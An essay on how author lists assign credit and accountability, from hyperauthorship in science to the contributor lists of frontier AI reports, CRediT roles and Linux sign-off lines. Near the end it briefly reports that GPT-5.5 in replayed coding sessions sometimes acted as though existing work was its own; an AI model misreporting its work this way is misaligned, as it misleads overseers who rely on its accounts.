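# Credit and Accountability in Many-Author Work, from Scientific Papers to Frontier AI Systems

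## How scientific papers came to have so many authors, and what a name on a paper means

The byline of a scientific paper is the list of authors under its title. Around 1900 it usually had one name. Most papers now have several authors and a few have thousands, so it has become harder to tell what any one name means.

A byline serves two purposes. It gives credit, the recognition that a person receives for a piece of work, such as citations, jobs or prizes. It also assigns accountability, the duty to explain and correct the work and to bear consequences if the work was bad. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, ties the two together: whoever takes the credit should understand that responsibility comes with it. (Accountability differs from liability, a legal duty to pay or suffer a penalty for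 harm, which can exist without personal fault.)

Suppose four people publish a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A clinician designed the study and treated the patients, a doctoral student collected the measurements, a statistician analysed them, and the head of the department read the final draft. The paper reports that the drug works. Two years later a reader discovers that the statistician's code swapped the labels of the two groups, so the patients who improved were the ones who never took the drug. All four had taken credit for the paper on their CVs, but responsibility for the error is harder to assign. The statistician made it, but the clinician might have noticed that the result did not fit what happened on the ward, and the head of department approved the text. A reader cannot learn from the byline who did which part, let alone whether one of them or all four must answer for the mistake.

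### From one author to thousands

In 1900 about 7% of papers in biology, chemistry and physics had more than one author, and by 1960 around 60% did. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Co-authorship also grew in fields without expensive laboratories, so such laboratories cannot be the whole reason. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers with a co-author in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000, and over roughly the same decades the share in mathematics rose from 19% to 57%. The exception was the arts and humanities, where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

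The number of authors per paper has continued to rise since. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) analysed 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 and found an increase in all 23 fields they studied. In computer science, the average went from 2.6 to 4.6. Medical papers now average more than six authors, and mathematics papers fewer than three. The researchers excluded the very longest author lists from these averages, so a few physics papers with enormous lists cannot account for the increase.

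In *Hyperauthorship*, Cronin (2001) used the title word for massive levels of co-authorship, mainly with biomedicine in mind. Cronin thought multiple authorship in that field had grown so much that it put the trustworthiness of scientific publishing in question. The paper contrasted two models of authorship. The "standard model" is the set of classical assumptions about what an author is and what authorship commits a person to. Under the "radical model", which some biomedical researchers had proposed, journals would replace authors with a list of contributors, stating what each person did.

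High-energy physicists also had long author lists but worried about them less. In May 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass under 5,154 names. According to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015), only nine of the paper's 33 pages deal with the experiment and the data, and the names fill the rest; both teams list everyone because they see no fair way to split the credit. Guinness World Records' *Most authors on a single peer-reviewed academic paper* now gives the record to a February 2021 study of surgery during the pandemic, with 15,025 authors in 116 countries. The study covered more than 140,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *Global COVID-19 surgery study scoops scientific world record*. That is an average of about nine patients per author.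 Collecting data on nine patients is useful work, but it is far from what Cronin's standard model assumes an author has done.

Many writers set the threshold for hyperauthorship at 100 names, which isn't useful in fields like philosophy, where author lists are much shorter. In *Identification of hyperauthorship in scientific publications*, Sánchez-Jiménez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) looked for a limit that would fit each field and year. They divided over 52 million publications from 2003 to 2024 into 310 categories and treated hyperauthorship as a statistical outlier, meaning an author list so long that it probably didn't result from the field's ordinary way of collaborating.

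The textbook test for outliers is bad at identifying excessive author lists. Sánchez Jiménez (2025), in *Hiperautoría e inflación de coautorías*, a talk on the same research, gives figures for library and information science in 2003. Of 5,604 papers, 3,087 had one author, 1,347 had two, and the longest list had 13 names. A box plot flags any value that lies above the middle half of the data by more than one and a half times the width of that half. The middle half of these papers had one or two authors, so the cut-off is 3.5 names. The test therefore flags every paper with four or more authors, which is 481 papers or about 9% of the total, though hardly anyone would call four authors excessive.

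After trying 14 methods in 103 configurations, the team settled on one that uses a power law, a curve on which larger values become rarer at a regular rate. On one such curve, lists of 40 names are a quarter as common as lists of 20, and lists of 80 are a quarter as common as lists of 40. For each category and year, the team found the length above which the lists began to follow such a curve, and required that length to exceed the list lengths of 95% of the papers. They then fitted an ideal curve to the lists above that point and set the threshold at the length below which 90% of the fitted curve falls. They discarded unstable estimates.

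The thresholds range from 3 authors, in some social sciences in the early 2000s, to over 40 in recent medicine and physics. Philosophy has a threshold of 8. Averaged over all fields, the threshold rose from about 10 authors in 2003 to 16 in 2024, while the average number of authors per paper rose from 3.57 to 5.60. The share of papers above the threshold grew only from 0.81% to 1.01%, though in medicine it nearly doubled, to 1.60%.

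These percentages need some care because the threshold varies by field. If everybody in a field pads the byline, the threshold rises and padded papers look normal. The method identifies papers that are unusual for their field and period, but it doesn't show whether the people named on them did the work. Sánchez Jiménez recommends it to editors only as a sign that a paper needs a closer look.

### Why the lists grew

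Author lists have grown partly because some research needs more people. *From lone genius to wisdom of the crowd*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, traces the long lists in physics to US funding of large scientific collaborations after the Second World War. A particle detector needs thousands of people, and a trial across 116 countries needs people in each of them. Specialisation also adds authors, on a smaller scale. The drug trial needed a clinician to treat the patients and a statistician to analyse the data, and neither could have done the other's job.

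Other causes have to do with rewards. *More Papers, Not More Output* gives the arithmetic, and *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) is concerned with early-career researchers, for whom the length of a CV matters a great deal. If N researchers produce P papers with an average of k authors each, and every author lists every paper, then the average CV gains

(P × k) / N

entries. Ten researchers who each write one paper alone get one entry apiece. If they put four names on every paper, the average CV gains four entries, and there are still ten papers. This works because evaluators commonly count each paper in full for every author. Khan and Tozal (2025), in *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science*, blame that habit for much of the abuse of authorship, and they compare two Google Scholar profiles to show how far it can go. The physicist Richard Feynman has 157 publications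 and 138,773 citations. A research software engineer who took part in large experimental collaborations has 1,775 publications and 321,088 citations.

People will add names to a paper when doing so takes nothing from the other authors and benefits the person added. Sánchez Jiménez calls authorship an "unlimited currency" for paying for services, supporting colleagues and thanking supervisors. Listing someone who did not contribute enough to qualify as an author is usually called honorary or gift authorship. The head of department in the drug trial may well be an honorary author. A ghost contributor is the opposite, someone who did substantial work but whom the paper does not name. Vasilevsky, Hosseini and colleagues (2020), in *Is authorship sufficient for today's collaborative research?*, mention junior scholars and industry researchers as common ghosts. They also describe the dispute over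 who made Dolly, the cloned sheep, in which one complaint was that technicians may do all the work on a paper and appear only in the acknowledgements.

### Who qualifies as an author

To call an author honorary, one needs a rule about what an author must do. The best-known rule is ICMJE's. It has four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
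2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content;
3. approval of the final version;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part receive a proper investigation and an answer.

People who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or edited the language should be named in the acknowledgements rather than listed as authors. Anyone who meets the first criterion must get the chance to meet the second and third, so that senior authors cannot shut out a student by never showing them the draft.

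ICMJE (2013) added the fourth and newest criterion after cases in which editors asked about possible misconduct and an author replied, in effect, that somebody else had done that part. Anyone who signs a paper is now answerable for every problem found in it, including problems in other people's parts. In ICMJE's example, which resembles the drug trial, a clinician who designed a study and cared for its patients must have confidence in the biostatisticians among the co-authors and help settle any question about their analysis, but need not be able to redo it. Each author must know who did what, avoid collaborators whose work looks doubtful, and help find the answer when a question comes up. So all four authors must act on the swapped labels, although only one of them made the swap. ICMJE applies the same reasoning to chatbots, which it bars from bylines because they cannot be responsible for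 a paper's accuracy and integrity.

This rule is demanding but workable for four people, and hard to take literally for 15,025. ICMJE makes no exception for large groups. Every member named as an author in the byline should meet all four criteria and have full confidence in the work of the others. A group may, however, publish under a collective name and list some members as collaborators, who are not authors. Authors mostly have to enforce the criteria themselves, since ICMJE tells editors not to arbitrate disputes over who qualifies, but to refer those disputes to the institution where the work took place.

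### Telling teamwork from padding

Nobody disputes that both real teamwork and honorary authorship exist. The difficulty is to say how much each has contributed to the growth.

Cunningham and colleagues compared five computing and engineering journals and found longer author lists in those that attract interdisciplinary work, such as *AI in Medicine*, than in specialised ones, such as *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. This fits the teamwork explanation, since collaboration has an obvious purpose in interdisciplinary work. But author counts had risen in all five journals since 1990, so interdisciplinary work cannot explain the whole increase.

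Citation counts also give some evidence for the value of teamwork. In science and engineering, papers with several authors received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations reduces this advantage by only 5 to 10%. The advantage probably wouldn't have grown if most of the added authors had contributed little, though a famous honorary author may also attract readers.

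Cunningham and colleagues then looked for signs of padding in productivity. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four authors got a quarter, and added up each person's shares for each year. If people simply spread the same effort over more papers, this total should stay level. It fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. It fell by more than 20% in the last five years of the data, but that drop is hard to interpret because the database adds new papers with a delay. The researchers suggest gift authorship as a possible reason for the decline, and concede that the time spent coordinating large teams could be another.

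The measure is less informative than it looks. The shares in any paper add up to one, so the average per person is just the number of papers divided by the number of different people who published that year. Adding a head of department who has other papers that year to one more byline changes neither number. The average falls only when papers gain authors who would otherwise have published nothing that year. Some of them may be gift authors, and others may be technicians whom an earlier generation would have left out.

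Surveys get closer to the matter, at least in the health sciences. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled the results of 19 of them, all of low methodological quality, and the answer depended heavily on how the surveyors put the question:

| What the surveyors did | Researchers with an honorary co-author on the paper in question |
|---|---|
| Asked for the researcher's opinion, with no criteria | 26% |
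| Asked for an opinion after pointing to the ICMJE criteria | 18% |
| Asked what each co-author did, then applied the ICMJE criteria | 51% |

*Beyond genuine collaboration* cites a similar jump in postgraduate medical research, from 18.0% to 55.2%. The higher figures probably include many people who did real work, such as running the experiments, but did not work on the draft. They do not meet ICMJE's rule, but their colleagues do not consider them honorary authors. Quoting the 51% as a rate of free riding therefore overstates how common it is.

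A name on a paper can't reflect contribution if a department automatically adds a senior member, such as its head, to every article it submits. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* pooled ten surveys of health researchers, in which 20% reported that their department did this. About half of the researchers surveyed thought the practice was rarely or never justified.

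All these surveys measure how common honorary authorship is. They do not show that it has become more common, and a 1998 study had already found it widespread in medical journals. I think real collaboration explains a good part of the growth and padding is frequent in medicine, but no one has yet measured how much of the growth is padding.

### Recording who did what

Even an honest byline doesn't show who did which part, so many journals print a contribution statement listing what each named person did. The standard vocabulary for these statements is CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, which became an American national standard in 2022, according to *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* by NISO, the standards organisation that maintains it. Five of its 14 roles concern planning and running a project: conceptualization, methodology, funding acquisition, project administration and supervision.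 Six cover the research itself: investigation, data curation, formal analysis, software, resources (supplying materials, patients or computing) and validation. The other three are visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing.

In the drug trial, the statistician would be listed under formal analysis and software, and the student under investigation and data curation. A reader who spots the swapped labels would know whom to ask first. CRediT does not settle whether the head of department should be an author. Khan and Tozal take it to recommend authorship for anyone in any of the 14 roles, but NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* states that the taxonomy is not designed to determine authorship and can also describe the work of people who are not authors. Funding acquisition, for example, is a CRediT role, but under ICMJE's rules it does not by itself make anyone an author.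 None of the 14 roles carries a duty to answer for the whole paper. Supervision and validation come nearest, but both describe work on the project and include no promise to deal with errors that surface later.

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, now publish reports on them with hundreds or thousands of names, or with none. If such a system is faulty, who should explain the fault, correct it and bear the consequences? One view is that each contributor should answer for a recorded part, as if a CRediT statement also made each person responsible for their part. Another is that the organisation should answer as a whole, so that outsiders never need to know who did what. A third is that a named officer should answer for all the work, including what others did, as a guarantor does for some scientific papers. Which of these is workable depends on whether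 anyone can calculate shares in joint work, whether contribution records are true, and who is actually blamed when joint work fails.

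## What the contributor lists of frontier AI reports record and leave out

The developer of a frontier AI system usually describes it in a technical report, a system card (a published account of the system's testing, risks and safeguards), or both. The contributor list at the back of such a report is the closest thing the system has to a byline. AI developers have no shared rule like ICMJE's for compiling these lists, so each company decides whom to name and what to reveal about them.

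The lists are easier to compare with a real mistake in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states in a footnote that part of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, got into GPT-4's training data by accident. A model that has already seen a test will probably score too well on it, so OpenAI excluded BIG-bench from its results. Anyone who wanted to know how this happened would have to find the people who handled the data.

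### Four ways to list contributors

An outsider can tell fairly easily from OpenAI's list whom to ask first about how BIG-bench got into the training data, though the list doesn't identify who let it in. It sorts about 280 names by task, with each group in alphabetical order. Thirty-six people are listed under data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and one of them has the title "Dataset sourcing and processing lead". Eight people are listed under "Contamination investigations", meaning searches for leaks like this one, and three of them also belong to the data group.

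Other titles, such as "Hardware correctness lead" and "System card co-lead", are just as specific. The heading "Training run babysitting" covers two dozen people who looked after the main training run. OpenAI also credits lawyers, finance staff and the person who organised the credits. The list has a few slips, with two people appearing twice among the company's own adversarial testers and one tester listed by first name only.

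Nobody has a title that covers GPT-4 as a whole. One person is "Overall lead" for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning and alignment, the later stage in which OpenAI trained the model to give the kind of answers the company wanted. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is listed with five others under "Additional contributions", with no description of what any of them did. On the title page OpenAI asks readers to cite the work as "OpenAI (2023)", so the company is the author of a work whose parts are credited to individuals. Later that year OpenAI credited work on GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, in much the same way, but on a separate web page, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023).

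Meta grouped contributors by time worked instead of by task. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines a core contributor as someone who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration, and a contributor as someone who worked on it for at least a fifth. *AI Hyperauthorship*, an October 2024 post on the blog Language Log, counts 222 core contributors and 311 others, for a total of 533 people.

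The rule is clear, and a manager can apply it without judging whose work mattered, but it measures only time spent on the project. In a 15-month project, an engineer who spent two months fixing a fault that would have ruined the training run would be left off the list, because the minimum is three months, while a colleague who did routine work for ten months would be a core contributor. The list also omits people's tasks, so it would be of little help to someone tracing a leak in the data.

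Meta had given more detail a year earlier. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) divided its 68 authors into science and engineering leaders, technical and management leaders, core contributors and contributors, and thanked two executives separately. One of those executives is a core contributor to Llama 3. The lists don't show whether he did different work on Llama 3 or Meta changed what it counts as contributing.

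Both groups in the Llama 3 list are alphabetized by first name. The bibliography entry that Language Log quotes begins with Abhimanyu Dubey, but by 2025 Google's researchers were citing the same paper under Aaron Grattafiori, apparently because Meta had added him to the list. Most citations of a paper with a long author list print only the first author or the first few, so the most visible credit for Llama 3 depends on alphabetical order.

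The longest list, in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has 3,295 names but no roles, groups or rule for inclusion. A closing note describes an effort by "over 3000 individuals", including researchers, engineers and operations staff. The list includes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, without marking their positions. If test questions had leaked into the model's training data, an outsider could not tell from the list whom to ask about it.

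Google calls the order of the list random. However, the first 43 people's first names, starting with Gheorghe, Eric, Mike, Ice, Noveen and Inderjit, have initials that spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". Even if each initial had a one-in-ten chance of matching the message, which is generous for letters like U and Y, the chance of all 43 matching would be 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>, so somebody arranged at least the start of the list. The joke is harmless, but it means that Google's only statement about the order is untrue for those 43 names.

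Apple (2025) also lists contributors in random order in its report on the models behind Apple Intelligence. The byline is "Apple", and the report thanks about 400 people by name without giving their roles or a rule for inclusion. Alphabetical order wouldn't indicate contribution either, but it would help readers find a name.

### What developers published in 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download, still names its contributors. DeepSeek (2026) names 318 people who worked on its V4 models, without listing their individual tasks. It puts 270 under "Research & Engineering" and 48 under "Business & Compliance", in alphabetical order of first name. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed alphabetically in the first group. Eleven people appear with initials instead of a given name, and DeepSeek doesn't explain why.

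An asterisk marks the ten who had left the team. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the format and gives an asterisk to two people who had none in the V4 list. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026), from the American company Poolside, also marks people who have left and lists partnerships and delivery staff in a separate group. The asterisk matters for accountability because a person who has left the company may still be able to explain a fault but can no longer correct it.

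It is harder to tell whether Moonshot, another Chinese developer, names its contributors. *PACE* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, credits Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 report in its bibliography to "Kimi Team" followed by many individual names, ordered by surname. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites the same report, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 report of July 2026, under "Kimi Team" alone. A citation that names only a team is therefore poor evidence that the developer withheld its members' names.

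Some developers still give roles. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), on models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, groups people by their main role, such as acquiring data for the base model. It gives authorship to those who contributed directly to the models, to related artifacts or to their release. It also describes contributions as "fluid" and crossing team boundaries, a caveat that applies to any such list. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026), on Alibaba's model, lists names alphabetically in only two groups, core contributors and contributors.

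OpenAI's 2026 safety documents look different from its 2023 report. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opens without a byline and uses "we" to mean the company throughout its account of the testing. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, also uses "we" this way. OpenAI may still credit people elsewhere, as it did for GPT-4V on a page separate from the system card, but readers who start with the safety document see the company before any individual contributors.

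The table compares the lists for which a count is available.

| System and source | Year | Names | Rule for inclusion | Order | Roles | Anyone named for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | 2023 | About 280 | None stated | By task, then alphabetical | Tasks, and titles for many | No, only for parts |
| Llama 2, Cucurull and colleagues | 2023 | 68 | None stated | By tier, then by surname | Leadership and contributor tiers | No single person; 13 people in two leadership groups |
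| Llama 3, Grattafiori and colleagues | 2024 | 533 | A fifth of the project's duration; two thirds for core | By tier, then by first name | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5, Google | 2025 | 3,295 | None stated | "Random", after a 43-name message | None | No |
| Apple Intelligence models, Apple | 2025 | About 400 | None stated | Random | None | No |
| DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | 2026 | 318 | None stated | By department, then by first name | Department only | No |

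Meta's contributor list for Llama 3 is less detailed than the one for Llama 2. Google's lists vary in detail. *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), which describes an image generator, defines core contributors as those with "significant impact throughout the project", contributors as those partially involved, and advisers as those who gave guidance. The Gemini 2.5 list has no such definitions. But *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026), a Google paper about a test for research agents, again names people by task, separating those who designed the experiments from those who ran them.

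Team size might explain part of this, since sorting a few dozen people by task is much less work than sorting 3,295. But DeepSeek-V4 has only slightly more names than GPT-4, and its list is far less informative because DeepSeek chose to leave out the tasks and titles that OpenAI recorded.

### Why companies name people, or don't

Developers say they name people to give credit. Google wants to acknowledge "the dedication and hard work of each contributor", and Apple thanks its contributors for their work. OpenAI's page for GPT-4V says the credits reflect the range of expertise the project needed. An ICMJE byline also makes the people named accountable for the work, which none of these statements does.

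None of these developers gives fear of recruitment by rivals as a reason for withholding names in its contributor list, though a list of specialists with their job titles is useful to a recruiter. Some developers act as if the risk doesn't worry them. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training method, yet it names the people who led the work on hardware, data and training. DeepSeek and Poolside even show which of their staff have left. Fear of recruitment may still be why some companies publish less, but for now that is only a guess.

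### Writing the report and building the system

In most sciences, the people who write a paper also did at least some of the research. In AI the writers and the researchers can be quite different groups, and the word "author" hides this. OpenAI listed 29 people under "Blog post & paper content", about a tenth of everyone it lists for GPT-4. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Korean model from the company Naver, also lists technical writing separately from training and evaluation, though some people appear in more than one group. DeepSeek calls all 318 people on its list authors, including the business and compliance staff, and Olmo 3 defines an author as someone who helped to make or release the models. One reader of the Language Log post objected to this usage and expected an author to have written some identifiable part of the text.

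A large share of the people on every list in the table might not meet ICMJE's second criterion, which concerns work on the text. Most of these developers call the people listed contributors rather than authors, so the lists aren't necessarily dishonest. But this leaves unclear whether each person is accountable for the system or for the report about it.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. In the BIG-bench accident, the people building GPT-4 made a mistake and the report described it correctly. In OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.5, by OpenAI's account, the test was wrong and the model had behaved acceptably. The model scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor, but OpenAI investigated and found that the test had marked down translations of hateful text, which its policies allow. The people who worked on training data should explain the first mistake,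 and the people who worked on evaluation should explain the second. If a contributor list merges builders, testers and writers, readers can't tell which group to ask.

### Who is missing

Data annotators are the most obvious ghost contributors. They write example answers or judge which of two answers is better, and developers train models on this work. For GPT-4, OpenAI names two product managers and an operations manager for "human data" but none of the annotators whose work they managed. The GPT-5.5 system card refers to annotators only as "human trainers". In the DeepSearchQA paper, Gupta and colleagues thank four reviewers by name but thank the "expert data annotators" only as a group.

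Leaving labellers off contributor lists is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects accountability. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 could behave badly on unsafe requests when the company's instructions to labellers had not been specific enough. An investigator trying to explain such a fault would want to see the instructions and talk to people who had tried to follow them. Printing thousands of contract workers' names might do those workers little good. A developer could instead name the firms that employed them and publish the instructions, which would help an investigator more than a list of names.

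Outside testers are credited unevenly too. OpenAI had over 50 experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour from GPT-4, a practice known as red teaming, and thanks 41 people by name. Google describes the outsiders who tested Gemini 2.5 for cyber, biological and nuclear risks only as independent external groups, though it names the developer who set the model up to play Pokémon in its thanks. OpenAI adds that taking part in red teaming "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans". The testers get credit for finding problems but bear no responsibility for the decision to release the model anyway, which seems right because they didn't make that decision.

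The lists in the table identify hundreds of people who built models, but none has a heading for the people who approved a release. GPT-4's comes closest, with a "Launch safety lead" and a "Release program management lead", but neither title shows whether its holder could have stopped the launch. The DeepSearchQA paper lists five senior people as "sponsors" who "sponsored the effort and provided technical guidance". That is more than most reports reveal about management, but the paper concerns a test, not the release of a model. For anyone who thinks a named officer should answer for a whole system, the most serious gap is that the lists don't identify who authorised the model.

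Developers also build on other people's work. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a published method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, and cited the researchers who devised it. The citation gives them credit without making them accountable, which is reasonable because they had no say in how DeepSeek used their method. Citations can also omit most of a large team. Google's report lists 3,295 names of its own, but its bibliography names only five Llama 3 authors, followed by "et al." The people who wrote the training text get even less credit. V4 was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and no contributor list could name everyone who wrote them.

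The most recent omissions from contributor lists are AI systems. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged using GPT-4 for help with wording and formatting. GPT-4 had a larger part in its own training, where copies of it judged whether answers met a written standard and those judgments were used as rewards. Google used Gemini to help control the quality of its training data, and Apple used a language model to write code that drew charts for training. By 2026 OpenAI's staff were programming with AI agents, including an unfinished version of GPT-5.5.

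None of these lists includes an AI system as a contributor. ICMJE's reason for keeping chatbots off bylines, that they can't be responsible for the work, applies here too. But leaving agents out omits information an investigator would need. If an agent wrote the code that let test questions into the training data, a list of human tasks would lead the investigator to an engineer who may never have read that code. The engineer may still be the right person to answer for it, but explaining what happened would require a log of what the agent did and who approved it.

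The agents' own accounts of who did what aren't a safe substitute for such a log. When OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions, it found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to show several kinds of mostly minor misbehaviour, including acting as though work that already existed was its own.

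## The view that each contributor should answer for a recorded part

AI developers' contributor lists give people credit for parts of a system, but being listed doesn't commit anyone to answering for their part. Some medical editors wanted lists to assign both credit and accountability. In 1997 Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed in JAMA, an American medical journal, that journals replace authors with contributors, as in the radical model that Cronin later described. Their reason, quoted in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026), was "to reflect the realities of multiple authorship and to buttress accountability". Smith, the editor of the BMJ, agreed. His *Authorship is dying* (1997) called the concept of authorship "so broken that it should be scrapped" and announced that the BMJ would print lists of contributors, together with guarantors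 who answer for the whole paper.

ICMJE was more cautious. It had discussed Rennie's idea in 1996 but kept authorship, adding only that journals might require authors to specify their contributions. One worry at the time was that calling everyone a contributor would obscure responsibility further.

The proposal has survived mainly in a milder form. In *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (2018), McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, mostly journal editors and publishers, keep the word "author" but change who qualifies. ICMJE requires an author to work on both the research and the text, but McNutt and colleagues accept either, and they also count writing new software for the project. The statistician in the drug trial could therefore be an author without working on the draft. In return, authors must agree to be "personally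 accountable" for their own contributions.

ICMJE still requires the clinician to help resolve questions about the rest of the paper, so the clinician must make sure the statistician explains and corrects the swapped labels. A pure version of the view, in which people answer only for their own part, would drop this duty. Kiermer and colleagues come closer to this version. They think it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for everything, and ask that at least one team member take responsibility for the whole.

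### The argument in steps

When each contributor's part is recorded, a reader who finds a mistake can look up whom to ask. McNutt and colleagues want journals to store each author's roles in a form that computers can search, linked to the author's ORCID, an identifying number for researchers. They present this mainly as a way to track credit, but it would also help trace errors. If a statistician swapped the labels in one trial, an editor could find the other papers for which the same person did the formal analysis and have them checked. McNutt and colleagues also argue that a record made while the authors are finishing the paper is likely to be more accurate than one pieced together later, when somebody is up for promotion. This is surely also true of a record pieced together later to find out who was responsible for an error.

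The second step is about fairness to specialists. The clinician can't check the statistician's code, and a team drawn from several disciplines may have nobody who can judge the entire manuscript. Rules that ignore this may also discourage people from helping. A mathematician who knows a technique that a neuroscience project needs has little reason to get involved if authorship requires her to help write a paper about brains and answer for its recordings. Under the contributor view, she answers for the mathematics.

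*Against Authorship*, a paper summarised by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, considers the harder case of someone who worked on a project but doesn't believe its results. They deserve credit for the work, but it would be odd to treat them as vouching for the conclusion. The paper proposes splitting authorship into four roles: contributor, spokesperson, writer and guarantor.

The third step is that unearned names become harder to justify, because every author must have an identifiable role in the research. A head of department who only read the final draft would have to claim such a role. This step is weaker than the other two, because CRediT includes supervision and funding acquisition, and heads of department can often truthfully claim one of those. Supporters of contributorship regard this as an advantage, since someone who raised the money can get credit for that without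 pretending to have written anything, and a hiring committee that doesn't care about fundraising can ignore it. But then the head may remain an author, and the record only makes it easier to see why. The step also depends on people describing their roles honestly.

Kiermer and colleagues give a practical reason why journals still have authors. Hiring and promotion committees look at authorship, and there is no dependable way to make them consider contributors. If a journal moved someone from the author list to a contributor list, that person could lose credit for the work while still being responsible for it. Kiermer and colleagues therefore prefer to keep authorship and add a description of what each author did.

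Even the milder proposal has spread slowly. Kiermer and colleagues surveyed a selection of journals in May 2025 and found that only some had adopted the 2018 recommendations, although most had been represented in the group that wrote them. Universities are no further along. Of 145 American research universities with authorship guidelines on their websites, 61 explicitly connected credit with accountability.

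### What contribution records have made visible

Contribution statements have at least let researchers study who does what. For *Behind the Byline*, Assraf and Fire (2025) collected 403,000 articles, mainly from PLOS One and Nature, and wrote a program to translate free-text statements into the 14 CRediT roles. The program first searches for keywords such as "draft". If it finds none, it picks the role whose sample sentences are closest in meaning. It also matches initials in the statement, such as "J.S.", to names in the byline, such as John Doe Smith. In a test on 100 articles, about 95% of these matches were correct.

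The result was 5.6 million tasks for 1.58 million author mentions, about three and a half tasks each. Reviewing and editing the text was the most common task, at 16% of the total, while software was only 2%. People early in the byline tended to do the software and formal analysis, while supervision and funding were concentrated towards the end. The order of names therefore gives some information about roles on average, but a reader with a question about one paper needs that paper's contribution statement.

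Assraf and Fire also compared the busiest and least busy author of each paper. On papers with two authors, the busier one had on average 2.28 times as many tasks as the other. The ratio was 3.28 with five authors, 4.13 with ten and 4.73 with twenty. Arithmetic alone would produce some increase, because the highest and lowest of twenty numbers usually lie further apart than those of two. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of effort. A student who spends three years collecting data may get one role, while a professor who comments on the plan, the analysis and the draft may get three. That is a serious problem for dividing credit, but it matters less for accountability, because a reader who has found an error in the analysis wants to know who did the analysis and doesn't much care who worked hardest.

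Standard roles also let researchers see how the division of labour changes. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) used the CRediT statements of 117,211 PLOS ONE papers from 2018 to 2025 to study how it changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They sorted the 14 roles into six groups and calculated the share of each team that worked on each group, adjusting for factors such as field and team size.

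By 2025 the share of a team credited with ideas and methods was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022. In a team of ten, that is one person fewer on about every fourth paper. The share credited with writing fell by 2.7 points, with coordination by 1.4, and with carrying out the research by 0.9. Work on data and software had been spreading to more team members before 2022, but this stopped. Individual authors also took on a slightly narrower range of tasks and shared fewer of them with their colleagues. Nearly all of these changes happened in newly formed teams. The researchers found little change in teams where exactly the same authors had published together before.

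Their explanation is that a language model gives one person some of the skills that used to require a colleague. The data fit this explanation but can't establish it, because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The changes are also small over a longer period. Two co-authors had on average 52% of their combined tasks in common in both 2018–2019 and 2024–2025, because the overlap rose and then fell.

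The trend both helps and hurts accountability. If fewer people work on each task, the right person to question is easier to find, but fewer colleagues know enough about a neighbouring task to notice a mistake in it. CRediT also has no entry for the language model, so if one person now writes with a chatbot what two people used to write together, the statement lists one writer and does not show that anything has changed.

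### Signing for a contribution

Anyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, makes a promise about it, whereas accepting a CRediT role involves no promise. The person ends the explanation of the change with "Signed-off-by" and their name. Under the rules in the Linux kernel's *Sign your work*, this line certifies that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. The promise covers only where the code came from and whether the project may use it, not whether the code works.

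Other lines deal with quality, and the documentation for Gerrit, a code review tool, also includes the kernel's definitions of them. "Tested-by" means that the named person successfully ran the change in some environment. "Reviewed-by" means that the person did a technical review and found the change fit for inclusion, but expressly does not guarantee that it will work as intended. A change can therefore carry three names, each with a different commitment. If the drug trial had used such lines, readers would know whether anyone besides the statistician had run the code.

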